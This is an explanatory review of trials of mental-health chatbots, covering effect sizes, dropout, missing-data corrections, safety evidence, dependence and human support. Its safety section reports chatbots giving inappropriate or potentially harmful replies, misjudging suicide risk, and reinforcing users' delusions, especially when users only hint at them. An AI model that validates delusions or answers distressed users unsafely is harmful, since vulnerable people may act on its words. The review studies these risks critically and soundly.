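Sohn and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues found such a pattern for depression, but Gong and colleagues and Hang and colleagues did not. For anxiety, Hang and colleagues used trim-and-fill, which estimates how many unfavourable trials are missing and adds imaginary ones to balance the results. Adding two trials reduced the effect from 0.18 to a non-significant 0.12.

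Unpublished trials are one possible cause, and the choice of participants is another. Some of the largest trials enrolled people regardless of their symptoms, including 1,489 Canadian students in a trial of an app called Minder and 836 health workers in the Malawian trial. Most participants in such trials had little room to improve, so the effects would be small even if researchers published everything. Egger's test can't distinguish between the two explanations.

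Zhang and colleagues tried a more elaborate correction and concluded that significant results were about 3.5 times more likely to be included than others. Correcting for that should lower the average effect, but their average rose from 0.41 to 0.54. This suggests that the method is unreliable with so few trials, or that they misread its output.

### How certain are the reviewers?

Sohn and colleagues rated 35 of the 39 trials they reviewed at high risk of bias, mainly because participants knew what they had been given and rated their own symptoms. Zhang and colleagues rated none of the 14 trials they reviewed at low risk. Du and colleagues judged the risk of bias from measurement to be low because the trials used validated questionnaires. That judgment is too lenient, because people's hopes can affect their answers even on a validated questionnaire.

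Two reviews found larger effects in better trials. Hang and colleagues found this for depression and argue that the literature may underestimate chatbots' effects. In Gong and colleagues' review, the effect on anxiety was 0.55 in trials at low risk of bias and 0.22 in those at high risk. But only two trials were in the low-risk group, and only one of Hang and colleagues' 15 trials met all six of their quality criteria. This is too little evidence to conclude that better trials would find larger benefits.

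Three of the review teams used GRADE, a standard system for rating the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomized trials starts at high, and reviewers lower the rating for problems such as bias, inconsistent results or imprecision. Gong and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues both rated the evidence on depression and anxiety at the end of treatment as low, so the true effects could differ substantially from the averages. Shao and colleagues rated the evidence from comparisons with waitlists and light alternatives as low, and from comparisons with other chatbots as very low.

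### What happens after three months?

In 2023, He and colleagues pooled longer-term results and found no statistically significant effect for most outcomes. Among the 2026 reviews in the table, only Gong and colleagues pooled results from after treatment ended. They used the longest follow-up each trial reported, often just a month. The effect on depression was 0.32 across nine trials, compared with 0.55 at the end of treatment. The effect on anxiety was 0.19 across eight trials and was not statistically significant.

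The benefit for depression may have faded less than these numbers suggest. Gong and colleagues assumed a correlation of 0.73 instead of 0.85 for follow-up scores, and the lower value inflates effects less. If the assumptions applied to every trial, the effect in the usual units would fall from about 0.30 to 0.24. The comparison is rough anyway, because most of the trials had no follow-up and so count only towards the first figure.

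Only four of the trials in Gong and colleagues' analysis followed people for three months or more, and one of those continued to six months. The average effect in the four was 0.28 for depression and 0.32 for anxiety, but both intervals include zero as well as effects above 0.7. Mindsurf's six-month results would add far more people to this evidence, but the women in that trial could still use the app at that point, so the results show that a benefit can last while people have access, not that it lasts after a course of treatment ends.

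## How many people drop out or stop using the chatbot?

About one in five people who get a chatbot in a trial don't answer the final questionnaire. Many more stop using the chatbot, often within weeks. Researchers call both "dropout", but only the missing answers can bias the comparison between the groups. People may stop using the chatbot because they find it useless or because they feel better.

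*Attrition in Conversational Agent–Delivered Mental Health Interventions* (Jabir, Lin and colleagues, 2024) pooled 41 randomized trials published by June 2022. On average, 22% of people in the chatbot groups did not complete the assessment at the end of treatment. The figure was 18% in trials of up to eight weeks and 27% in longer ones. A 16-week trial described in *Artificial intelligence in college students’ mental health education* lost about a quarter of its participants, close to the average for longer trials.

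Chatbot groups also tended to lose more people than control groups. The odds of leaving were 22% higher with a chatbot in the shorter trials and 33% higher in the longer ones, although the confidence interval for the shorter trials just includes no difference. Jabir and colleagues label these figures as log odds ratios, but the intervals only make sense for ordinary odds ratios. One likely reason for the higher dropout is that people on a waitlist stay in the trial because they still hope to get the treatment, while people who already have the chatbot and dislike it have less reason to stay.

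The table shows both kinds of dropout in the main trials.

| Trial | Missing outcome scores | Use of the chatbot | Payment and reminders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woebot, students (Fitzpatrick and colleagues) | 17% at about two weeks (9% with Woebot, 31% with the e-book) | 12 check-ins on average in two weeks | $10 per assessment; a message from the app every day or two |
| Wysa, NHS patients (Meinert and colleagues) | 39% at 12 weeks (30 of 76) | 12 of the 30 people analyzed never used it | No payment; reminders from the app |
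| Therabot (National Elf Service) | 3% over eight weeks (7 of 210 withdrew or were lost) | Used on 24 days on average | Daily prompts for four weeks |
| Kai (Shoshani and colleagues) | None reported at 12 weeks; 36% three months later | 83% active in week 4, 61% in week 12 | Academic credit; automated reminders |
| Mindsurf (Angelucci and colleagues) | 5% at one month, 6% at two, 18% at six | 82% active in week 1, 36% in week 8, 10% in week 26 | $15 for taking part |
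| Limbic Care (McFadyen and colleagues) | 17% at six weeks in each group | Opened 2.9 times in week 1, once in week 6 | £9 an hour for surveys, plus a £3 bonus for completing all six |

Individual use varied widely around the averages. One person sent Therabot a single message, while another sent 1,557. Among the 18 patients who used Wysa, the number of messages ranged from 20 to 1,180.

Shoshani and colleagues report 12-week scores for all 977 students they randomized in the Kai trial, and say that everyone in the Kai group used the app in the first week. Credit and reminders would have helped, but a complete set of answers after three months is very unusual, and only 64% answered three months after that. The article describes no method for filling in missing scores, so it is unclear whether every student answered. The earlier report of the same trial counted 995 students. The 18 missing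 from this one may have dropped out, but even a 2% loss over 12 weeks would be remarkably low.

### How dropout can create a benefit

Suppose 200 people join a trial of a chatbot that has no effect, with 100 in each group. In both groups, half recover on their own and finish with a PHQ-9 score of 8, and the other half finish at 14, so the true average is 11 in each group.

Everyone on the waitlist answers the final questionnaire. In the chatbot group, 40 of the 50 people who haven't improved get fed up with the app and ignore the researchers' emails. That leaves 50 people with a score of 8 and 10 with a score of 14:

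$$\frac{50 \times 8 + 10 \times 14}{60} = 9$$

The chatbot now appears to lower depression by 2 points, although it did nothing.

A false benefit can appear even when both groups lose the same number of people. If 40 people also left the waitlist because they had recovered and no longer wanted treatment, the waitlist average would rise to 13 and the false benefit would double to 4 points.

Dropout can also make a chatbot look less effective than it is, for example if people leave the chatbot group because they feel better. A large difference in dropout between the groups is a warning sign of bias, but it doesn't show the direction of the bias. Zhang and colleagues cite 15 percentage points as the threshold for serious concern. Two trials in their meta-analysis exceeded it, with differences of 34 and 24 points. The first Woebot trial, with a difference of 22 points, also exceeded it.

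### What the usual corrections assume

Fitzpatrick and colleagues filled in the missing scores in their Woebot trial by multiple imputation. For Limbic Care, McFadyen and colleagues used a mixed model, which estimates the change over time from every score that people did provide, without filling in the missing ones. Someone who answers for three weeks and then stops still contributes three weeks of data.

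Both methods assume that scores are "missing at random", meaning that people who left did about as well, on average, as people with similar recorded answers who stayed.

In the invented trial, weekly questionnaires would make that assumption more reasonable. The 40 people who left the chatbot group would already have reported several weeks without improvement, and either method could use those answers to correct much of the error. If researchers had only starting scores, the future dropouts might look like everyone else, and the false benefit would remain. The Limbic Care trial had weekly surveys, while the Woebot trial had one assessment before treatment and one after. Even with weekly surveys, researchers can't tell whether someone got much worse after their last answer.

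Fitzpatrick and colleagues found no significant differences at the start between students who stayed and students who left. That is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't show how the students who left felt two weeks later. No test can settle this without their scores, which are missing.

### A worst case for the first Woebot trial

Researchers can instead ask how bad the missing scores would have to be to change the conclusion. After imputation, the average PHQ-9 score in the Woebot trial was 11.14 with the chatbot and 13.67 with the e-book, a difference of 2.53 points. The dropout percentages correspond to 3 missing students out of 34 in the Woebot group and 11 out of 36 in the e-book group. (That makes 14, while the overall figure of 17% counts 12, perhaps because two students gave partial answers.)

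The most extreme analysis gives the missing Woebot students the worst possible score, 27, and the missing e-book students the best, 0. If the other students' averages were close to the published ones, the Woebot group would then average about 12.5 and the e-book group about 9.5, making Woebot look harmful by 3 points. That scenario is not credible, but it shows how much 14 missing people could change the result of a trial of 70.

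A gentler version moves the missing scores gradually. Suppose the missing Woebot students did *k* points worse than the imputation assumed, and the missing e-book students did *k* points better. Each group's average shifts by *k* times the share of the group that is missing, so the benefit disappears when

$$k\left(\frac{3}{34} + \frac{11}{36}\right) = 2.53, \qquad k \approx 6.4$$

An error of 6.4 points in opposite directions is unlikely, so the estimate that Woebot helped is fairly robust. But the result stops being statistically significant at a *k* of only about 1, so the claim that chance can't explain it depends on a small assumption about the students with no follow-up data.

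Missing data could change Therabot's result much less. Even if all seven missing people had been Therabot users with depression, and each had done 10 points worse than the others, the advantage at four weeks would have fallen only from 3.5 points to about 2.5. Mindsurf's result is in between. Its benefit at six months would disappear if the missing women in the app group were about 4 points more depressed than those who answered, and the missing women in the control group were about 4 points less depressed.

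Angelucci and colleagues also asked the women about their mood every week by WhatsApp, and women with the app were 9 percentage points less likely to reply. To account for this gap, the researchers used Lee bounds, a less extreme form of worst-case analysis. The method removes the surplus of people from the group that replied more. It calculates the effect once without those who gave the best answers and once without those who gave the worst, which produces a low and a high estimate. The main results don't depend on these messages, because the longer surveys had no such gap.

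### Most people stop, and the benefit can remain

Mindsurf has the most detailed record of use. Of the women offered the app, 87% downloaded it, 82% used it in the first week, 56% in the fourth, 36% in the eighth and about 10% in the twenty-sixth. Women with six months of access used it for an average of about four hours in total. Those active in the first week spent 12 to 17 minutes a day on it, and those still active after two months spent about 7 minutes a day. Of all sessions, 37% started between 9 pm and 6 am, when a therapist would be hard to reach.

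Most of the improvement lasted even though most women stopped using the app. Overall mental health was about 0.30 standard deviations better with the app after one month and 0.25 better after six months, by which time nine in ten women had stopped opening it. The weekly messages suggest that much of the benefit came early. Women with the app were already 10 percentage points more likely to report a happy mood after one week, and the difference peaked at around 20 points in weeks four to six.

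Before seeing the results, economists and mental health experts predicted that about a third of the women would be active at eight weeks, which was almost exactly right. But they expected an improvement of only 0.12 standard deviations at that point, less than half of what the trial found.

Angelucci and colleagues suggest that the women learned something early and kept doing it without the app. Women in the app group reported more breathing exercises, writing about their feelings and regular sleep routines, although the researchers had not named these practices as an outcome in advance. In a further analysis, better sleep and healthier daily behaviour accounted for between a third and a half of the benefit. That analysis can't establish whether these changes came before the benefit, since feeling better also helps people sleep and exercise.

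The result could also reflect a lasting effect of being made to wait rather than a benefit of the app, because the control group was still waiting for the app at six months. A comparison with a group given another program would help separate the two explanations.

People also drop out of treatment with human therapists. Angelucci and colleagues cite dropout rates of up to 50% for in-person psychotherapy. In the Kai trial, 72% of the students in group therapy attended at least 10 of the 12 sessions, while 61% of the Kai group were still using the app in the final week. The two measures aren't equivalent, but they provide no evidence that a chatbot keeps people engaged better than weekly appointments do.

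### Does more use bring more benefit?

In the Kai trial, students who sent more messages improved more. Every 100 extra messages over the 12 weeks was associated with a GAD-7 anxiety score about one point lower, after Shoshani and colleagues adjusted for starting symptoms, loneliness, social support and how secure students felt in close relationships. The pattern for depression was similar. The researchers treat use as a central reason some students benefited more than others.

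But the students decided how much to write, and the adjustments can't remove every difference between a student who sends 50 messages and one who sends 400. Heavy users may be more motivated, have more free time or be less exhausted by their symptoms. Students may also have kept writing because they were improving. The researchers counted messages over the same 12 weeks in which the symptoms changed, so the correlation can't show which came first. Randomization doesn't solve these problems because it determined only who got Kai, not how much they used it.

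The Limbic Care trial shows that a link between heavier use and greater improvement can be misleading. McFadyen and colleagues split each group into heavier and lighter users, and found that anxiety fell by about 0.9 points more over six weeks among the heavier users. They take this as a sign that the materials worked. But the randomized comparison suggests otherwise, since the app group used its materials much more than the workbook group and did not improve more. This is an imperfect test of dose because the app and the workbook also differed in other ways.

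Mindsurf's researchers ran a cleaner test of the effect of longer access. After three months, they randomly chose half of the women with the app to keep full access for another three months, while the other half kept only the mood diary. Both halves had started with the same app, and random assignment made them similar in motivation, free time and recovery so far. The researchers could therefore attribute any later difference to the longer access.

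Women with longer access used the app for 68 minutes (39%) more than the other half, who used it for roughly 174 minutes. Their mental health, sleep and daily behaviour were no better at six months. This is stronger evidence about dose than the correlation in the Kai trial, because the women did not choose how long they had access.

The experiment can't show, though, whether twice as much use in the first month would have helped, because the additional use came late and amounted to about five minutes a week. With roughly 400 women answering in each group, the margin of error is about 0.14 standard deviations, so the result doesn't rule out a small benefit. Most women had also stopped by then, so a benefit to the few who wanted to continue would barely change the average. If one woman in six gained 0.3 standard deviations from the extra months, the group's average would rise by only 0.05.

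A few months of access to an app like Mindsurf is probably enough for most people. That doesn't mean a few minutes are enough, or that people who still find the app useful should stop using it.

### Use outside a trial

Most of these trials paid people or gave them credit for answering questions, not for using the chatbot. Outcome data can therefore stay nearly complete even when use falls sharply, as happened with Mindsurf. Jabir and colleagues report that earlier research on mental health apps linked payment and reminders to lower dropout. In their own review, dropout was higher in trials of chatbots used without human support than in trials with it, but other differences between the trials could explain this.

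Surveys can also increase use. McFadyen and colleagues sent no reminders to open Limbic Care, but they acknowledge that their weekly questionnaire about it was an indirect reminder. They encouraged people to use the materials four times a week, or 24 times in all, but people opened the app an average of 9.6 times.

Many of the least committed people also leave before a trial begins, so they aren't counted as dropouts. Of the 2,923 women eligible for the Mindsurf trial, about a quarter didn't complete the next survey, and a tenth of the rest didn't sign the pledge to keep taking part. Use still declined quickly among the women who had done both.

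The Wysa trial came closest to ordinary conditions, since the patients came through a health service and were not paid. Meinert and colleagues considered incentives but worried about exploiting a vulnerable group. Of the 625 patients they invited, 99 agreed to take part. People interviewed for the trial said reminders prompted them to use the app, but that it "was very easy to ignore". In the Wysa group, 12 of the 30 people analyzed never used it. Meinert and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of smartphone programs for depression with a similar result, in which an average of 41% of participants never downloaded the program.

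A service that offers a chatbot to everyone on its list should therefore expect less use than most of the trials recorded, and a smaller average benefit if many people never open it. Mindsurf's early gains suggest that getting people to start matters more than keeping them using it for six months.

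## Do the trials show that chatbots are safe?

The trials suggest that serious harm is uncommon among the kinds of people they enrolled, but they don't show that therapy chatbots are safe. Most were too small to detect rare harms, and many excluded the people a bad reply would be most likely to endanger. Their methods for detecting harm also differed so much that their results are hard to compare.

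### How to look for harm

A trial can report no harm because the researchers didn't look for it. They need to define what counts as an adverse event before anyone joins. If they decide afterwards whether a bad week counts, knowing which group the person was in may influence them. Medical researchers usually call an event serious if it causes death, threatens someone's life, puts them in hospital or leaves a lasting disability.

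Researchers also have to ask participants about harms, since few people will write to a research team to say that an app made them feel worse. Researchers who ask everyone at every assessment will record more adverse events than those who wait for complaints, so a more careful trial can make a chatbot look more dangerous. For the same reason, they have to ask the control group the same questions.

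Some questionnaires measure the unwanted effects of treatment. The Negative Effects Questionnaire, written for psychological treatments, lists effects such as new symptoms, hopelessness and dependence on the treatment. People answer whether each one happened, how badly it affected them and whether they think the treatment caused it.

Ordinary symptom scores can also reveal harm. The deterioration rate is the share of people whose scores worsen by more than a set amount, such as 5 points on the PHQ-9. Some people in any group will get worse, so the rate means little without a control group. The averages and standard deviations in the Therabot trial allow a rough estimate of this rate. If the changes in score followed a bell curve, about 10% of people with depression on the waitlist got at least 5 points worse in four weeks, compared with about 3% of those with Therabot. This would mean that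 Therabot prevented more deterioration than it caused. But an estimate that assumes a bell curve could easily miss two or three people whom the chatbot badly harmed, so finding them would require a count of actual cases.

### What the trials recorded

National Elf Service reports that the staff who checked Therabot's replies stepped in 15 times because of safety concerns and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply. The 106 people in the Therabot group sent roughly 27,600 messages, so staff corrected about one reply for every 2,100 messages. That rate is low, but each person sent about 260 messages on average. If every correction involved a different person, about one user in eight received a reply that needed correcting.

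These counts don't show how dangerous the replies were or whether anyone acted on them. The 15 safety concerns may also have had more to do with the participants than with the chatbot, since people with depression sometimes mention suicide whether or not they are using a chatbot. In Dartmouth's announcement, Michael Heinz, who led the trial, acknowledged the risk that "patients can say anything to it, and it can say anything back".

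The trial of Kai recorded no serious adverse events, according to ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026). Distress rose briefly in 4 of the 336 students with Kai and 5 of the 331 in group therapy, and nobody left the trial because of an adverse event.

Those figures can't include everyone who got worse. In the later report of the trial, the average GAD-7 score in group therapy rose by 1.18 points across 324 students, or about 382 points in total. The scale only goes up to 21, so five students could have contributed at most 105 points. At least 19 students must have become more anxious, and the real number was surely much higher. The researchers evidently used "adverse event" to mean something narrower than getting worse. That is a reasonable definition, but readers then also need the deterioration rate. Shoshani and colleagues report how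 many students moved from above the threshold for anxiety to below it, but not how many moved the other way.

Angelucci and colleagues did compare severe symptoms between the groups in the Mindsurf trial. Averaged over the three surveys, 7.5% of women with the app had severe depression, compared with 10.0% of those without it. For severe anxiety, the figures were 14.0% and 16.1%. Very low well-being and high stress were also less common among women with the app. This is better evidence than a count of complaints, because the researchers asked nearly 2,000 women the same questions whether or not they had the app.

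It still shows only the net effect. After adjustment for differences at the start, the app reduced the share of women with severe depression by 2.7 percentage points. The result would be the same if the app had lifted 3.7% of the women out of severe depression and pushed another 1% into it. The researchers couldn't read the conversations to look for such cases, and the PHQ-8 has no question about suicidal thoughts.

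In the Wysa trial, Meinert and colleagues phoned participants after three weeks to ask about technical problems and adverse events, and later checked their NHS notes. They found no adverse events in the notes, but point out that the notes would include only what patients had told the service or what a crisis service had reported. Four people used the app to request urgent help, and it flagged suicidal language from a fifth. People reviewed the alerts, and all five users were directed to appropriate services.

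The trial comparing scripted and generative Woebot had a more thorough safety plan. Campellone and colleagues set guidelines in advance for stopping the trial, and monitored both groups through their conversations and at each assessment. Before the trial, testers posed as 42 invented users and tried to make the chatbot break its rules. Afterwards, two members of the team checked each of the 2,207 generated replies. None contained medical advice, a diagnosis, offensive language or an answer to an off-topic question. Neither group had a serious adverse event or any adverse event related to the app.

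But a reply could pass all those checks and still be bad, as the cheerful message to the hungover user did. The reviewers worked for the company that made the chatbot, and the trial lasted only two weeks.

### Why an alert is not a harm

*User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* (Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot study without a control group by the American company Spring Health. In late 2025, 125 adults with at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety used a generative chatbot for two weeks, and the company paid them for the time they spent using it. Software checked every conversation for signs of danger, and a clinician read each flagged conversation within two hours.

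Ten people (8%) triggered an alert, and none of them needed a phone call. Five alerts concerned possible self-harm, but none of these users had expressed suicidal thoughts. They had written about things like panic attacks, the death of a loved one or feeling like a burden. Two alerts concerned possible harm to others, after users described things like a hypothetical situation, and three concerned possible harm from others, after users described things like an ordinary conflict.

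The 8% is therefore a rate of false alarms. The company had made the software oversensitive because the chatbot was new, which is sensible but creates work. At the same rate, a service with 10,000 new users would have to review about 800 conversations in two weeks. Reviewing only the flagged conversations also can't show whether the software missed someone in danger.

### What can zero events rule out?

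Suppose each user has the same probability *p* of a serious adverse event. The chance that none of *n* users has one is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with seeing no events, statisticians look for the *p* that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is called the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For the 336 students with Kai, the limit is 3/336, or about 0.9%. At that rate, groups of 336 students would average three serious events, but about one group in twenty would have none.

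| Trial | Chatbot users | What researchers did not find | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kai (ReachMD) | 336 | Serious adverse event | 0.9% in 12 weeks |
| Spring Health (Graupensperger and colleagues) | 125 | Alert that needed a phone call | 2.4% in two weeks |
| Woebot, generative version (Campellone and colleagues) | 81 | Serious or app-related adverse event | 3.7% in two weeks |
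| Wysa (Meinert and colleagues) | 30 analyzed | Adverse event in NHS notes | 10% in 12 weeks |

The true rate of serious harm among Kai's users could be close to zero, and these results don't show that it is likely to be 0.9%. But the trial can't distinguish a rate of zero from one of several per thousand, and that difference matters a great deal for a product with millions of users.

The rule also assumes that researchers would have learned of every event. If they would have learned of only half, the limit for Kai doubles to 1.8%. They could well have missed events after the 12 weeks, since more than a third of the students didn't answer the follow-up questionnaires three months later.

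Ruling out a serious event rate of one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 users without an event. Even that wouldn't be enough, because some people with depression are hospitalized whether or not they use a chatbot. Researchers would have to show that the rate is no higher with the chatbot than without it. The Mindsurf trial had fewer than 1,000 people in each group, but a trial would need about 4,700 in each for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in serious events, from 0.5% in the control group to 1% in the chatbot group.

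### Who couldn't take part

The Kai trial excluded students with current psychosis or acute suicidality and anyone in psychotherapy or taking psychiatric medication. Spring Health excluded people with a serious mental illness and anyone who had thought about suicide or self-harm in the previous two weeks. The Wysa trial excluded people with suicidal thoughts, recent psychotic symptoms or a personality disorder, and anyone who had received specialist mental health care in the previous two years. The Woebot comparison was less strict and accepted people with suicidal thoughts unless they had a plan, intended to act or had attempted suicide in the past year.

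These rules are reasonable because nobody should test an unproven chatbot on a person in crisis. Meinert and colleagues considered dropping their limits on symptom scores when recruitment was slow, but noted that this could have put patients at greater risk.

The rules can still make a chatbot look much safer than it would be in general use. In an invented example, a chatbot seriously harms 5% of users who have recently had suicidal thoughts and 0.1% of everyone else. If a trial excludes the first group and enrols 336 people, the researchers should expect 0.3 events and will probably see none. If the company then releases the chatbot to the public, and a tenth of its users have recently had suicidal thoughts, the overall rate is

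$$0.1 \times 5\% + 0.9 \times 0.1\% = 0.59\%$$

That is about six times the rate among the people in the trial, even though the chatbot hasn't changed.

Exclusion criteria don't always remove many applicants. Of the 1,032 students assessed for the Kai trial, only 33 met an exclusion criterion such as a severe psychiatric disorder or current therapy. But students with severe problems may not have applied if the advertisements listed the exclusions. Screening also assesses people only on the day they join. The Wysa user whose suicidal language set off an alert had entered a trial that excluded people with suicidal thoughts.

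Two of the larger trials enrolled people with more serious symptoms. Most participants in the Therabot trial had symptoms of major depression, and the Mindsurf trial set no upper limit on how distressed participants could be. These results make it less likely that chatbots are safe only for people who are nearly well. But neither trial was designed to test a chatbot on people with psychosis or in a suicidal crisis.

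### Harms reported outside the trials

Much of the public concern about chatbots involves suicide and delusions. Families have sued chatbot companies over suicides, and journalists have described people whose delusions grew as they talked to a chatbot. These cases can't show how often such harms occur or whether the chatbot caused them.

*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, published by Diel, Torous and colleagues in August 2026, found 119 articles on these harms, but it remains unclear how often most of the harms occur or how much they affect users.

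Of the 29 studies of chatbots used for mental health support, only two examined patients' own conversations with chatbots. Eighteen sent a chatbot invented messages, or compared chatbots on a standard set of them, and graded the replies. The chatbots usually gave adequate safety information when a message mentioned suicide, but they sometimes misjudged how serious a case was or gave inconsistent and potentially harmful answers.

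Tests with invented messages can show that a chatbot is capable of a dangerous reply, but not how often users receive one or whether they follow it. These tests also tend to start with an empty chat, while many people return to long conversations. Diel and colleagues note that replies can get worse as a chat goes on.

*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, an article from April 2026, argues that the danger often builds over days or weeks. A few users drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis. Others lose sleep, use the chatbot compulsively, become preoccupied with it or withdraw from people, even if no single reply is unsafe. If this is right, checking replies one at a time, as the Woebot team did, would miss some of the harm. Trials would also have to measure sleep and social contact repeatedly, as the Mindsurf trial did. Both improved on average in that trial.

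The evidence on delusions is especially limited. Diel and colleagues found seven articles, six of them theoretical. In the seventh, researchers tested several chatbots with invented users whose delusions grew stronger. The chatbots were more likely to reinforce a delusion when the user only hinted at it. Chatbots could plausibly cause harm this way, which is a good reason for caution, but nobody has measured how many people are affected.

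The review covers only harms, so it can't show whether chatbots do more harm than good. Diel and colleagues also didn't grade the quality of the studies. Much of the research concerns general assistants and companion apps, which people use without clinical oversight, so its findings may not apply to a purpose-built chatbot in a monitored trial. Likewise, results from monitored trials may not apply to chatbots used without oversight. In the Kai trial, for instance, a human support team was on call around the clock, according to a news release on EurekAlert!, so the trial's clean safety record can't be attributed to the chatbot alone.

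### Can people become dependent on a chatbot?

Diel and colleagues found 36 articles on dependence, more than on any other harm. In one study, 76% of 1,000 users of language-model chatbots showed light to moderate dependence. But researchers measured dependence with questionnaires that nobody has checked against clinical assessments. They mostly adapted these from questionnaires about smartphones or social media, or wrote their own. Some don't distinguish between needing a chatbot for company and relying on it for homework.

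More than half of the articles report correlations at a single point in time. They link dependence to loneliness, depression and anxiety, but people may turn to chatbots because they are lonely. A study that followed 3,843 adolescents supports this explanation. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression.

Diel and colleagues found no randomized trials focused on harm, although one study they describe comes close. It randomly assigned 981 people to different conditions, and outcomes did not differ significantly between them. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse social and psychological outcomes and more signs of dependence. As with the link between use and improvement in the Kai trial, this link can't show whether the heavier use or the worse outcomes came first.

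The therapy trials contain some indirect evidence about attachment to chatbots. Nicholas Jacobson, who helped develop Therabot, told Dartmouth that the team hadn't expected people to "almost treat the software like a friend". In the Kai trial, the loneliest students wrote the most, and 76% of users wanted to keep the chatbot afterwards. Shoshani and colleagues warn that a strong attachment to a chatbot could make people less motivated to seek human company. They used loneliness only to predict who would benefit, so their results don't show whether students became more or less lonely.

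The results for Mindsurf are more reassuring. Women with the app felt about 0.2 standard deviations less isolated than the control group, and the difference lasted six months. Most also stopped using the app without being prompted, which suggests they weren't dependent on it.

Mindsurf's experiment with longer access also tested what happens when people lose access to a chatbot. The women who lost access after three months did no worse, on average, than those who kept it. But many of them had stopped using the chatbot before they lost access, so a few devoted users could have suffered without noticeably changing the average.

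Therapy chatbots can shut down, as Woebot did, and people may be relying on them when it happens. After the companion app Soulmate shut down, researchers interviewed 58 of its users, and some compared the experience to the death of a loved one.

### Do chatbots keep people from getting other help?

Even if all its replies are good, a chatbot could also do harm if someone who needs treatment decides that the chatbot is enough. The best evidence against this comes from the Mindsurf trial, in which women with the app were more likely to see a therapist than those without it. If the app were replacing therapy, this should be clearest among women with mild distress, who might feel that they no longer needed a therapist, but their use of therapy didn't change significantly. Angelucci and colleagues also found no effect on the use of antidepressants or anti-anxiety medication.

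The Wysa trial had similar results, though with far fewer people. Patients with Wysa averaged 5.7 NHS therapy sessions during the trial, and those without it averaged 5.9. One person in each group turned down the service or the treatment. These figures cover only the 46 patients with final scores, so they could exclude people who dropped out of both the trial and their therapy.

The Kai trial is the main reason to doubt that chatbots are safe, because students given the chatbot became less likely to say they intended to seek therapy. The trial excluded people who were already in therapy, so it couldn't show whether a chatbot leads patients to quit therapy.

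Average numbers of therapy visits could also hide the most dangerous kind of delay, in which someone in a crisis keeps typing to a chatbot instead of calling for help. Data on emergency department visits and calls to the local crisis line would have been a more direct test. Meinert and colleagues had planned to collect those data but ran out of time because of delays in getting the trial approved.

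## What does human support add to digital therapy?

Human support makes digital therapy slightly more effective against depression, at least in the short term. People who did internet CBT with a supporter finished with PHQ-9 scores about 0.8 points lower than people who did it alone, and the difference was larger when depression was more severe. Most of this evidence comes from online courses of texts and exercises, without chatbots. Human support may add less to chatbots, which already respond to users.

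### What the person does

The least involved form of human support is monitoring for risk. Software flags worrying messages, and a clinician decides whether to act. In the Spring Health pilot, alerts were rare enough that reviewing them took little time, but someone always had to be available to do it.

Checking a chatbot's replies can catch bad advice, but it takes a lot of staff time. At 15 seconds per reply, reading the replies to the roughly 27,600 messages in the Therabot trial would take 115 hours, or about an hour per user. Therabot's staff checked replies after users had seen them. Approving replies beforehand could prevent harm, but someone writing at 2 am would have to wait for an answer.

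A coach helps people do the exercises and encourages them to continue. This took 15 minutes a week by message in one trial described below and 45 minutes by video call in another.

Therapists can also alternate their own sessions with software. HealthDay's *therapist led online cognitive behavioral therapy aids depression* (2026) describes a British trial of 334 adults in which this approach was effective compared with usual care. The treatment combined online materials with nine therapist sessions by instant message, so it still needed a lot of a therapist's time.

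Software can treat milder cases while staff treat more severe ones. *National Implementation of Perinatal Mental Health Treatment* describes an Australian self-help program for depression around childbirth that offers coaching only to women with higher scores. This focuses staff time on fewer women, but it depends on correctly identifying who needs coaching.

### Guided against unguided courses

*Internet-based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Depression* (Karyotaki, Efthimiou and colleagues, 2021) provides the most detailed comparison of guided and unguided courses. The researchers obtained participants' original records from 39 trials and analyzed 8,107 people from 36 of them. In guided courses, a person helped with the therapy itself, live or by message. Unguided courses offered only automated messages and technical help. The average course had eight sessions over nine weeks. The researchers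 left out programs that ran only on smartphones, which excludes most therapy chatbots.

Only five trials compared guided and unguided courses directly. The others compared one or the other with a waitlist or usual care. A network meta-analysis can use both kinds of trial, because it can estimate the difference between two treatments by subtracting their effects relative to the same comparison group. Guided courses lowered PHQ-9 scores by 3.3 points more than waitlists did, and unguided courses lowered them by 2.5 points more, so the estimated benefit of guidance was 0.8 points (95% interval 0.2 to 1.4).

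| | Guided | Unguided |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage over a waitlist (PHQ-9 points) | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| Advantage over usual care (PHQ-9 points) | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| Average share of sessions completed | 76% | 54% |
| Symptoms at least halved, everyone | 48% | 37% |
| Symptoms at least halved, moderate depression at the start | 46% | 39% |
| Symptoms at least halved, moderately severe depression at the start | 55% | 40% |

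Given the spread of scores in these trials, 0.8 points is a standardized difference of about 0.15. Guidance may matter more for other problems. *Self‐Guided Psychological Interventions for the Treatment and Prevention of Eating Disorders* pooled 12 direct comparisons and found an advantage of 0.26 for guided programs.

Among people who started with a PHQ-9 score between 5 and 9 (mild symptoms), guidance made little or no difference to depression, though the intervals were wide enough to include a worthwhile benefit. The benefit of guidance grew with each step up in severity. Karyotaki and colleagues had individual participants' records, so they could compare people with mild and severe symptoms within the same trials, which is more reliable than comparing the averages of different trials.

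The researchers found no difference between guided and unguided courses six or twelve months after people joined. By then, both kinds of course had less effect. Guided courses were 1.1 points better than usual care at six months and 0.5 points better at twelve, though the interval for the twelve-month estimate included zero. Only eight trials contributed to each follow-up, but they were large. Guidance may therefore speed up recovery more than it changes long-term outcomes.

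A larger network meta-analysis, published in 2026, covers 141 trials, also includes apps and chatbots, and divides support into seven levels. Compared with usual care, the effect was 0.42 with individual feedback from a therapist, 0.31 with brief, standardized feedback from a coach, 0.30 with automated support and 0.15 with technical help alone. Most differences between levels were not statistically significant, including the difference between therapist support and no support. Technical help ranked below no support, but it is unlikely to make a course less effective, so the trials probably differed in other ways.

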